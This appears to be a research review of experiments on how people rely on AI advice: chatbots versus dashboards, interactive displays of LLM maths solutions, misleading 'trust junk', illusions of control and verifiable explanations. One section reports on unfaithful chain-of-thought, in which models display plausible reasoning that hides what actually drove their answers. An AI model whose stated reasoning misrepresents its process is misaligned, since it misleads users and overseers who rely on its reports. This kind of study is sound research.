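People who used a language-model chatbot to decide on loans accepted nearly all of the loan model's mistakes, but they had little chance of finding them. In two other recent experiments, people could work out the answers from the material they were given. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for decisions about a factory. The chatbot made the work feel easier but did not clearly improve the decisions. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), students caught more mistakes in solutions to maths problems when the solutions were shown in interactive displays rather than plain text.

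### A factory's data in a chatbot and on a dashboard

The 134 participants in the factory experiment were managers in manufacturing or related industries, recruited through Prolific. Sixty-four used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which looked up machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. The other 70 used a dashboard with charts and filters but no AI. Both interfaces drew on the same invented year of factory data, so the two groups had access to nearly the same information.

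Neither interface explained a model's prediction, but the experiment is still relevant because it separates the effects of conversation on people from those of an explanation's content.

Everyone did three tasks in the same order:

1. Find the day in May when the factory's consumption was highest.
2. Choose the cutting machine that would benefit most from an automatic power-down feature, and a second-best choice, by comparing how long the machines sat idle and how much energy they used while idle.
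3. Send a maintenance crew, a process crew and a quality crew to three machines from different families, based on indicators such as downtime, cycle time and the number of faulty parts.

Figliè and colleagues gave each task a complexity score:

complexity = pieces of information needed, added up over all steps + 2 × links between steps

The second task needs seven pieces of information and has one link, so it scores 9. The third needs 19 and has six links, for a score of 31.

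The table shows the average results. The workload figures come from NASA-TLX and are approximate because they are worked back from the paper's rounded categories.

| Measure | Highest day | Power-down | Three crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 3 | 9 | 31 |
| Accuracy, chatbot | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| Accuracy, dashboard | 86% | 83% | 50% |
| Seconds taken, chatbot | 81 | 209 | 380 |
| Seconds taken, dashboard | 118 | 181 | 339 |
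| Workload (0 to 100), chatbot | 14 | 23 | 40 |
| Workload (0 to 100), dashboard | 34 | 34 | 51 |

Across all three tasks, accuracy was 76% with the chatbot and 73% with the dashboard, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .188). People were faster and more accurate with the chatbot on the first task. On the other two, neither speed nor accuracy differed significantly.

The paper's discussion doesn't always match its results. The results support its statement that the chatbot was more accurate only in the first task (p = .021 in a follow-up test), but not its statement elsewhere that no single task showed a reliable difference. The chatbot's workload advantage roughly halved as the tasks got harder but was still significant in the third task (p = .006), although the discussion says it disappeared.

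The first task resembles the questions in the TalkToModel study, where people also found facts faster by asking for them. Twenty-nine of the 64 managers who used the chatbot pasted in all or part of a task at least once instead of rephrasing it. These managers took 59 seconds less per task than the other chatbot users, with no significant difference in accuracy or workload.

Figliè and colleagues suggest that the chatbot lost its advantage because harder tasks require people to compare many figures, which a dashboard keeps in view while a chatbot gives one answer at a time. But the hardest task always came last, after dashboard users had practised on two others, so the experiment can't separate the effects of complexity and practice.

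The accuracy scores for the harder tasks also depend on the researchers' judgement. For the power-down question, their formula gave idle time and idle energy equal weight. A manager who cared only about energy could reasonably choose another machine and would lose marks. The researchers describe the scores as agreement with their scoring model, so 47% on the third task doesn't mean that more than half the decisions were bad.

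Managers who rated their own data skills lowest scored 12 points higher with the chatbot than with the dashboard (p = .009). This hints that conversation helps people who struggle with charts, but the planned comparison between managers with the lowest and highest self-ratings was not significant (p = .106).

### Intending to rely on a chatbot

After each task, the managers rated how likely they were to act "based solely" on the interface's information, to act on it after getting a colleague's second opinion, and to act on it after checking with another analytical tool. The two groups did not differ significantly on the first rating (p = .438) or the second (p = .378). Chatbot users gave higher ratings on the third (p = .009), and this difference would remain significant after correction for testing three statements.

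These ratings measure what people expect to do, which can differ from whether they follow wrong advice. Suppose the chatbot names the wrong cutting machine. One manager says she would happily rely on the chatbot, but notices that the machine was hardly ever idle and picks another. Her colleague says he would never rely on a chatbot alone, then submits its answer because he is running out of time. Her ratings would suggest more overreliance than his, although only he followed the wrong advice.

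Figliè and colleagues make the same distinction. They chose to measure intention because only one of their interfaces used AI, and a dashboard offers no recommendation to accept or reject. They also warn that nobody has validated their three statements. Their database contains every message from the chatbot, so it should be possible to count how often the manager submitted the chatbot's wrong answers.

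The higher rating for relying on the chatbot after a check might reflect healthy caution, or people might simply see more sense in checking a chatbot against another analytical tool than in checking a dashboard, which is already such a tool. Either way, stating an intention to check took no effort, because participants had to use only the interface they were given and could not act on it.

It would be a warning sign if chatbot users stayed just as willing to act on the chatbot's information alone while their accuracy fell from 93% to 47%. The published tests compare the two interfaces with each other and don't show whether this happened.

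### Four displays of a maths solution

Zhou and colleagues measured whether 125 undergraduates at two American universities caught mistakes in solutions to maths word problems for schoolchildren. One problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A correct solution is to convert the width from 60 inches to 5 feet and the length from 120 inches to 10 feet, then multiply them to get 50 square feet.

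The baseline was a plain chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes on the way to an answer. The other three groups saw the same kind of solution in an interactive display:

| Display | How it presented the solution |
|---|---|
| Interactive text | Separate steps in sentences, which appeared one at a time |
| Interactive program | Lines of simplified computer code, which users could step through while following the value of each variable |
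| Interactive graph | A diagram with a node for each quantity and lines for the operations that connect them |

All three interfaces had buttons for moving forwards and backwards through the steps, which is a simple version of "select". They also showed the problem and a short summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour throughout. Users couldn't change a number to see the effect, or ask about a step they didn't understand.

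The researchers took faulty solutions from an existing dataset in which other researchers had inserted errors and marked the wrong step. The dataset had nine types of error, including arithmetic mistakes, wrong unit conversions, missing steps, invented facts and numbers miscopied from the problem. The researchers drew 50 solutions with each type of error, plus 50 correct ones, with four to seven steps each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, then converted all of them into the four formats.

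Each student judged ten solutions in one format. Nine contained an error, one of each type, and one was correct. Students who called a solution incorrect also had to say which step was wrong.

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
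| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

### Did the displays help people find errors?

A student who called every solution incorrect without reading any would have been right 90% of the time, which is better than any group's average. A display could therefore improve the first score just by making people more suspicious. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted to include every type of error without tiring people, and a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions.

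The scores still limit how many errors people could have missed. Readers of plain text misjudged an average of 2.65 solutions out of ten. Only one of the ten was correct, so they must have accepted between 18% and 29% of the nine faulty ones. The same calculation gives 5% to 16% for users of the graph. These ranges don't overlap, so the graph's users accepted fewer faulty solutions on average, however either group judged the correct one. The ranges for the other two displays overlap with the range for plain text.

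Suspicion alone can't explain the figures in the second column either. Someone who picked a step at random would be right 14% to 25% of the time. The graph's 19-point advantage over plain text is therefore better evidence that people understood what was wrong.

The paper reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = .004, for judging solutions, identifying the wrong step and time. Three different outcomes are unlikely to produce identical values, so at least two are probably copying errors. The paper also compares each display separately with plain text. A rough calculation from those statistics, assuming about 31 people per group, gives strong evidence that the graph helped people both judge solutions and identify the wrong step. It also supports the other two displays for identifying the wrong step, but the interactive text's advantage in judging solutions is borderline. No two displays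 differed significantly in time.

Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between the displays for any single type of error, and they conclude that the benefit extends across the types. But each student saw only one error of each type, and there were roughly 31 judgements per type and display, too few to show whether the displays help equally with miscopied numbers and missing steps.

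It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from interaction. The interactive displays had colours, a summary and a better layout, all of which would work on paper. No group saw a printed diagram, which might have helped as much as an interactive one. *Seeing the Reasoning*, an experiment on fact-checking, varied how the interface revealed a language model's reasoning, for example after a delay or on demand, and found no significant effect. People trusted and adopted the advice more when the reasoning was correct, but also when it expressed certainty.

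No group in the maths experiment saw only an answer, so it doesn't show that displayed reasoning is better than none. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) included that comparison. Displayed reasoning significantly increased people's trust in wrong answers. People who saw it were good at recognising correct answers but poor at detecting incorrect ones. Explanations that presented both sides gave more balanced results.

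The students may also have been unusually alert, because after a few faulty solutions in a row they had good reason to expect another. A student whose homework helper is nearly always right would probably read its solutions less carefully and miss more of its mistakes.

### Checking an argument and checking a forecast

The maths results look much better than those on loans and reoffending, but the task was also easier to check. If a solution to the bathroom problem converts 60 inches to 6 feet, a student who knows that a foot has 12 inches can see the mistake. Everything else she needs is on the screen, and one bad step is enough to reject the argument. She doesn't have to know anything about the language model.

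The loan officer can't check Ana's forecast in this way. Every score in the explanation may be right, and Ana may still repay the loan. Her repayment wouldn't prove that 62% was a bad estimate of her default risk, since 38% of applicants with that risk should repay. A clearer display of the explanation would help the officer confirm the arithmetic, which wasn't in doubt, but not the forecast.

The students could also have solved the problems themselves. Zhou and colleagues compare them to programmers reviewing a coworker's code, and say the results apply only to people who understand the content. A ten-year-old who is still learning to convert units could follow every line of the graph and still accept the 6 feet. She would be like the savers who could read Robex's messages but didn't know enough about investments to reject its bad advice.

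The researchers expect their designs to be useful for spreadsheets and medical diagnosis too. Spreadsheets seem a good fit, because a reader can recalculate a total. Diagnosis is only partly like a maths problem, because a doctor can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the symptoms listed, but she has to examine the patient to check the list.

### Displayed reasoning and the cause of an answer

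A language model's displayed reasoning may be a sound argument for its answer even if the model didn't reach the answer that way. In the maths experiment, the students couldn't have learned how a model reached its answers, because the errors came from a dataset and Claude only changed the format.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint in the question changes the model's answer but the displayed reasoning never mentions the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts a more direct example. Researchers at Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where the model had produced plausible reasoning to support an answer given to it in advance.

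Researchers can test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning without access to its internals by removing or changing that reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several such tests. A researcher can ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert a mistake into the reasoning, or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning it displayed.

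Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps. They stopped a model partway through its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the next step:

effect of a step = share of runs that reach the original answer from just after it − share that reach it from just before it

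In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The first check had no effect, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to 94%. A reader can't tell from the two sentences which check made a difference. Language models used as judges identified the steps that mattered somewhat better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was possible.

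People also struggle to tell which steps in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked participants to identify the step that had influenced a given later step. The researchers determined the correct answers by changing steps and measuring the effect. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was still right only 42% of the time.

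In the bathroom problem, if every step is valid, the area is 50 square feet, whatever happened inside the model. A student who has checked the steps has good reason to trust this answer, but she has learned little about whether the model will get the next one right.

The gap between a model's stated reasons and what influenced its answer matters more when the stated argument can't settle the question. Suppose a language model recommends refusing Ana's loan and writes that her debts are too high, but a colleague's negative remark in the file changed its answer. The officer checks her debts, finds the figure accurate and accepts the recommendation. He doesn't know that the remark influenced the model and the debts didn't. An interactive graph could make this worse, because its lines show how the stated reasons lead to the conclusion, and he could easily mistake them for a record of how the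 model decided.

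## Why interaction can raise confidence more than understanding

In several experiments, interaction or explanations raised people's satisfaction, trust or agreement with a model without clearly improving their decisions. The illusion of explanatory depth is one possible cause, and the lenders in Chromik and colleagues' experiment showed signs of it. Five other possible causes come largely from older research on subjects such as lotteries and forecasts.

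Of these possible causes, extra information has the most direct evidence from studies of model explanations, followed by fluent answers. Experiments on forecasts that people can adjust are large and consistent, but didn't involve explanations. The evidence for an illusion of control is weaker than its fame suggests. The idea that people choose what-if queries to fit their beliefs has the least direct evidence, although it is easy to see how such queries could mislead them.

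### Extra information

Opening another chart can feel like collecting more evidence. If the loan officer looks at Ana's importance scores, her counterfactual and a decision path, he has three descriptions of one prediction about whether she will repay. Their agreement should add little to his confidence, because they all come from the same model and the same five features and can agree perfectly even when the prediction is wrong.

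Oskamp found in 1965 that people who received more information about a case became more confident in their judgements but no more accurate. If explanations work the same way, users of select and mutate will grow more confident with each view they open, and users of dialogue with each reply, even when the new facts are irrelevant to the decision.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with explanations of an untrustworthy model. It predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. Because most people in the data passed, the model was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

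"Trust junk" is material in an explanation that makes people trust a model without helping them judge it. Correll and colleagues gave three groups different amounts:

- The baseline group (28 people) saw a candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note on who had developed the model.
- The second group (27) also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- The third group (28) saw all of this, plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results.

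All the added facts were correct. The researchers left out importance scores, which would have revealed that the model used only race and gender.

Participants judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. Those who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups (p = .0025 for the difference among all three). Their trust scores averaged 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the baseline group and 20.1 in the group shown accuracy statistics. They were also more satisfied with the explanation.

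The effect on judgements of fairness was less consistent. The baseline group rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9 out of 7, and both other groups rated it at 4.8 (p = .035). Ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics did not differ significantly. In written answers, 12 of the 28 baseline participants mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's rule. The additions increased agreement with the discriminatory model and trust in it, but the experiment gives only partial evidence that they made it seem fairer.

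Correll and colleagues also report that people who saw everything followed the model in "89.3% of errors", compared with 75.3% in the other groups. These figures could be the share of the model's wrong predictions that people accepted. If so, the averages for agreement and accuracy imply that the model was wrong about only one of the eight candidates, and the result depends on how people reacted to that candidate. The figures could also be the share of people's own mistakes that came from following the model, which would imply that it was wrong about nearly four.

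Some of the "junk" additions were somewhat useful. An accuracy of 93.7% is a sensible reason to follow a model if you don't know that nearly 95% of candidates pass. Seeing that three similar candidates passed is a reason to predict a pass, whatever you think of the model. But neither fact is a reason to think the model treats candidates fairly.

This experiment is the most direct evidence for any of the five causes, because the researchers randomly varied the explanation, kept the model the same, and measured trust and agreement. But participants couldn't choose, change or ask anything. The experiment shows what extra material can do once people see it, and interactive explanations usually let people see more. It doesn't show whether the effect is weaker or stronger when people choose the material themselves.

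### Fluent and long answers

People often judge how much someone knows by how easily and fully they answer. This works reasonably well with human experts, who tend to hesitate or keep their answers short when a question is beyond their knowledge. But a language model can write a long, fluent explanation of a prediction whether the prediction is right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people had more confidence in longer answers from language models, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

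This mechanism applies mainly to dialogue. It predicts that people will trust a chatbot's account of a model more than a chart with the same facts, and a long reply more than a short one. Suppose the officer asks why the model refused Ana. One system replies, "Debts: +18 points." Another explains in 120 words why a borrower's existing debts matter, then gives the same figure. The second reply tells him nothing more about Ana, but he may well find it more convincing.

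The life-insurance experiment with Robex comes close to testing this, because its text messages raised trust in unsuitable recommendations even though they contained no more information than the static graphic. But they may have raised trust by seeming friendly rather than knowledgeable.

The loan experiment by He and colleagues fits the idea less well, because users of the language-model chatbot accepted the most wrong predictions without reporting higher trust. Perhaps the chatbot's fluent replies made individual predictions more convincing without improving users' opinion of the system as a whole.

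To isolate the effect of fluency and length, researchers could give all participants the same facts and vary only the wording. TalkToModel would suit this test because it answers in prewritten sentences. Researchers could write a short and a long version of each sentence, then check whether the long version makes people accept more of the model's wrong predictions.

### Freedom to change the result

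People may accept a model more readily if they can alter its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) were trying to reduce underreliance on algorithms. They had found in earlier experiments that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm outperform the human.

Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test. They had nine facts about each student and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model, which the researchers told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, most participants had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's. The researchers varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose the model.

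| What participants could change | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| First study (laboratory): nothing | 32% |
| First study: 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| First study: every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second study (online): nothing | 47% |
| Second study: every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second study: every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Second study: every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

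Letting people adjust the model's forecasts slightly made them much more willing to use it, and had about as much effect as letting them make large adjustments. Yet moving a forecast from the 60th percentile to the 62nd can hardly correct an average error of 17.5 percentiles.

In a third study, with 818 people, the researchers assigned a method for the first ten forecasts. People who could adjust the model's forecasts were much more satisfied with the method than people who had to accept them unchanged. They were only slightly more confident that it had performed well, and that difference was not statistically significant. Similarly, in the insurance-quote experiment, extra options made people happier with the explanation but did not clearly improve anything else.

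After a second round of ten forecasts, people who had been able to adjust the model in the first round had more confidence in its forecasts relative to their own (p < .001). They had also been more likely to choose the unaltered model for the second round (30% vs. 12%). But Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on their own mistakes. Some of them may have overrated their own judgement rather than underrated the model.

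Using the model more was usually a good idea here. In the second round, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the unaltered model and 17.9 for those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles. But their greater willingness to use the model wasn't warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because the researchers produced it by changing the rules, not the model. They never tested a much worse model, so the freedom to adjust might have made people accept that one too.

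The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In an additional study, letting people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

This result is hard to apply to interactive explanations, because the officer's slider changes the applicant in a what-if query but not the recommendation on Ana's real application. In later experiments, the kind of control mattered. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* repeated the test with adjustable forecasts and also let some people influence the algorithm's input. Adjusting the forecasts clearly made people more willing to use the algorithm, while influencing the input had only a limited effect. In an experiment by Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), choosing the algorithm's training method also made people more willing to use it, but changing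 its input factors did not.

These results suggest that mutate should do little to increase acceptance when users can change only hypothetical inputs. Select and ordinary dialogue also give users no influence over the result. The adjustable graphic in the Robex experiment let users change the advice, but the researchers did not report that it raised trust.

In many loan decisions, people already have complete control over the result because they can overrule the model. Every participant in He and colleagues' experiment, including those in the control group, could do this, so that ability can't explain why the groups with explanations relied on the model more.

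### Control over chance

A stronger claim is that control raises confidence even when it has no effect on the result. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as overestimating one's own chance of success. She predicted that people would feel overconfident in a game of chance with features of a game of skill, such as competition or choice.

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's best-known experiment. Office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets that had pictures of football players on them. Twenty-seven people chose their ticket, and 26 received one that matched a ticket someone else had chosen. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked each person what they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

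In another of her experiments, some people learned their three lottery numbers on successive days, while others learned all three at once. When offered a ticket for a different lottery with clearly better odds, 64% of the first group and 32% of the second kept their original ticket. If the same thing happens with explanations, working through a model's controls might make people stick with its advice even when they have a better option.

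But a high selling price doesn't show that people expected to win. They may have liked the player on the card, or imagined how bad they would feel if they sold the winning ticket. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) also quotes a report by Kühberger and colleagues of four unsuccessful attempts to replicate the result.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In one, participants either chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, and won if the winning number was among them. Those who chose their numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 out of 9, compared with 5.45 for those who received them at random. In another, participants bet an average of 21 cents out of 50 whether or not they had a choice.

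Choosers sometimes gave higher ratings, but Klusowski and colleagues found a simpler explanation than an illusion of control. Suppose some people believe that the middle one of three identical tickets is lucky. If they can choose, they take it and rate it likely to win. If the experimenter assigns tickets at random, most of them get a different ticket and rate it lower. Choosers will therefore seem more confident, even though choosing didn't change what anyone believed about the tickets.

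*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. A computer placed a one-dollar prize at random in one of three boxes, and participants estimated the chance that each box held it. Unequal chances came from 22.0% of the people who had chosen a box, 22.2% of those who had been given one, and 20.7% of those who made their estimates beforehand.

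Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes very little, but wonder whether these tests address a weak version of the claim, because real lottery players often choose numbers that already mean something to them, such as birthdays. They also describe panic disorder patients who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Patients who had a dial that they believed could reduce the gas were less anxious, although the dial did nothing. Apparent control may therefore change how people feel about a situation without changing what they think is likely to happen.

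### Sliders that do nothing

The closest evidence from computer interfaces is also about feelings. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a slider that supposedly set how popular the posts in their Twitter feed should be. The slider increased their satisfaction by about one point on a 7-point scale, even when it shuffled the posts at random.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tried again with 762 people from a random sample of American households. Some had no slider, some had a working one and some had a fake one that shuffled the posts. Each person browsed for one minute. Having a slider raised satisfaction by an estimated 0.13 points on the same scale, and probably by less than 0.45. The fake slider's effect may be smaller than 0.13, because that figure seems to come from the largest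 difference between any two groups, which involved the working slider.

Only 28% of the people given the fake slider used it. Among these users, the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were also more satisfied. Merely having a slider had no clear effect, nor did clicking a button that only swapped the first two threads. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the small benefit came from people's expectations that the slider would work. But people chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

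If this carries over to explanations, select and mutate should make people slightly happier with a system, but only if they use the controls. That would fit the trust ratings of the operators who could choose their information. But in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment, people who controlled how a program generated counterfactuals rated their understanding lower than people without that control did.

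None of these studies directly tests whether useless controls make people trust a model's predictions. Researchers could test this by giving some loan officers a working debt slider and others a slider that returns random figures. If both groups trusted the model equally, the extra trust from the slider couldn't depend on what the officers had learned from it.

### Five what-if queries out of 2,048 applicants

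What-if queries can also raise confidence by producing answers that fit what the user already believes. Suppose a loan model uses eleven features, each with two possible values, such as high or low debt. There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations, and five queries show the model's predictions for only about 0.24% of them.

Suppose the model approves anyone with low debts. It also approves people with high debts if they have both a steady job and a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the borrower can't). Ana has high debts, a steady job and no guarantor, so the model rejects her. The loan officer believes that the decision depends only on debts. He runs five queries with low debts, each time changing one other detail, such as the length of Ana's credit history. The model approves all five.

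He now has five successful tests of a rule that is wrong for 256 applicants, or one in eight. These are the people with high debts, a steady job and a guarantor. He could have found the exception with one query by leaving Ana's debts high and giving her a guarantor. If he had picked five high-debt applicants at random, his chance of finding an exception would have been:

1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 76%

His problem was therefore more the way he picked his queries than how few he made. In 1987, Klayman and Ha analysed this habit of testing cases that fit one's belief. It isn't always a mistake. If the model had been stricter than the officer thought and required a long credit history as well as low debts, one of his low-debt queries would have exposed his misunderstanding. The habit fails when a model also approves applicants whom the user expects it to refuse.

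A few queries can be enough when the rule is simple and the user knows what kind of rule to expect. Suppose only one of the eleven features matters. The officer can change about half of them at once and see whether the prediction switches. If it does, the feature that matters is among those he changed. If not, it is among the rest. Repeating this with the remaining candidates, he finds it in at most four queries and can then predict the result for all 2,048 applicants. If the model instead adds a fixed number of points for each feature and displays the total, he needs eleven queries, one for each feature.

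What-if queries about the discriminatory bar-exam model could be useful or misleading, depending on the starting profile. Correll and colleagues' participants couldn't edit the profiles. If they could have, changing a Black man's race would have switched the prediction from "fail" to "pass" and exposed the discrimination immediately. But a participant who started with a white woman and changed only her race, then only her gender, would have seen "pass" both times. That participant could easily have concluded that the model ignores race and gender, because only changing both at once would have produced a "fail".

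Existing experiments don't show how often people mislead themselves in this way. Liu and colleagues found that users of interactive explanations paid more attention to age and race in at least one of their two reoffending tasks, but they didn't analyse which changes those users made. Most of the six lenders who thought aloud for Chromik and colleagues looked into exceptions, which is the opposite of this habit. Hsu and colleagues mention confirmation bias as one way expectations could make a fake slider seem to work. They also note that Vaccaro and colleagues' participants easily explained away posts that didn't fit the slider's setting.

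A direct test would compare people's queries with their confidence and with how well they predict the model's output for new applicants. If this mechanism matters, people who ran mostly confirming queries should be more confident than the accuracy of their predictions justifies.

### When interaction lowers confidence

None of these mechanisms makes higher confidence inevitable. Honeycutt and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who gave feedback to a model came to trust it less. Giving feedback differs from exploring an explanation because users try to correct the model rather than just examine it. Correcting a model may lower trust by making users notice its mistakes more.

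However, lower trust isn't automatically warranted. In earlier experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the people who abandoned algorithms had seen them make mistakes, but often turned to humans who made larger ones.

Interaction can also improve understanding more than confidence, as it did in the admissions experiment by Cheng, Wang and colleagues. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites Hoffman's conclusion, from a review of 34 explanation systems, that interactive adaptation contributes most to users' understanding but is used least. This supports building more interactive systems, but doesn't establish that their users will reject wrong advice.

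Interaction may raise or lower trust depending on whether it lets people see the model fail. A what-if query usually doesn't, because a hypothetical loan applicant has no repayment record to compare with the prediction. A loan officer would learn more about the model's reliability by checking its predictions for ten past applicants who have already repaid or defaulted.

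## What helps users catch the model's errors

A loan officer who checks a model on ten past applicants gets an idea of how often it is right, but can't tell whether it is right about a new applicant. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves such a decision only to the extent that it lets the officer verify whether the model's recommendation is correct. Most work on explanations has instead aimed to show how the model reaches its answers.

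### A maze and a loan

Their main example is an AI that predicts whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If the AI answers only yes or no, a person must solve the maze herself or trust the answer without checking it. If the AI also draws its route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a route only requires following it once, while finding one may require trying many dead ends.

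An explanation that lets users check the AI's answer can help even when the AI is inaccurate. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies 10% of pictures correctly and a person who classifies 80% correctly alone. If the explanation always lets her tell whether the AI is right, she can accept its correct answers and classify the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

Small changes to the question can stop an explanation from helping users check the AI's answer. If the AI claims that one of three exits is the nearest, a drawing of the route to that exit does little to verify the claim, because the user doesn't know how long the other routes are. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. The task also matters more than the explanation's format. Users can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted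 encyclopedia, but they can't confirm that a film review is positive from highlighted praise for the special effects, since the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Ana's loan is harder to check than any of these because nobody knows yet whether she will repay it. Fok and Weld describe two applicants with identical details and the same recommendation, one of whom defaults while the other repays. By the usual definition, following the advice is appropriate in one case and overreliance in the other, although nobody could have told the applicants apart. RAIR and RSR are also based on outcomes, so even a person with perfect judgement would score below 1 on uncertain forecasts. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the AI is expected to do better than the person.

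A table of 29 experimental results supports the argument that explanations help when they let people check the AI's answer. In 24 cases, the explanation didn't allow this. In 21 of those, the person and AI together failed to beat whichever was better alone. In the other three, they did beat both, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the remaining five cases, the explanation let people check the answer, and all five teams did better than either the person or the AI alone. Two of the five used interactive explanations, though the table doesn't show whether the interaction contributed.

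The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results were known. The five successful tasks were trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions. All have settled answers, which could make errors easier to catch regardless of the explanation.

"Only" is also a little too strong. The officer can't verify Ana's forecast from her importance scores, but they can still help him notice an error if he has the letter about her debts. Fok and Weld acknowledge that an explanation can expose a serious flaw, such as when a lung-cancer model highlights a mark outside the lung. They expect this to help rarely, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons and sometimes reach the right answer for bad ones.

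### The cost of checking

People may skip a check that is possible but tedious. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze experiments with 731 people that tested whether overreliance depends on the effort of checking. In each maze, participants had to find the real exit among four possible ones. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

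Vasconcelos and colleagues think of checking as a choice between costs and benefits. They don't give a formula, but a simple version would be that checking pays when:

p × q × V > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, q is the chance that checking reveals the error, V is the value of a right answer and c is the effort of checking. This leaves out the work of finding the right answer once an error is revealed. Fok and Weld's argument is mostly about q, which is close to 1 for a highlighted maze route and close to 0 for most loan forecasts. The maze experiments changed c and V.

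The table shows how much more often people accepted wrong suggestions under the first condition than the second. The estimates appear to be differences in log-odds. They can't be in percentage points, because one of the paper's intervals extends past 150.

| Comparison | Maze | Estimated difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No route vs. highlighted route | Easy (10 × 10) | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
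| No route vs. highlighted route | Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| No route vs. highlighted route | Hard (50 × 50) | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written route vs. highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written route vs. highlighted route | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent vs. 50 cents | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

Highlighting the route produced a clear drop in overreliance only in the hard mazes, where solving the maze alone took the most effort. If the difference of 1.74 is in log-odds, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the route. For example, if people with the route accepted 20% of wrong exits, people without it would accept about 59%.

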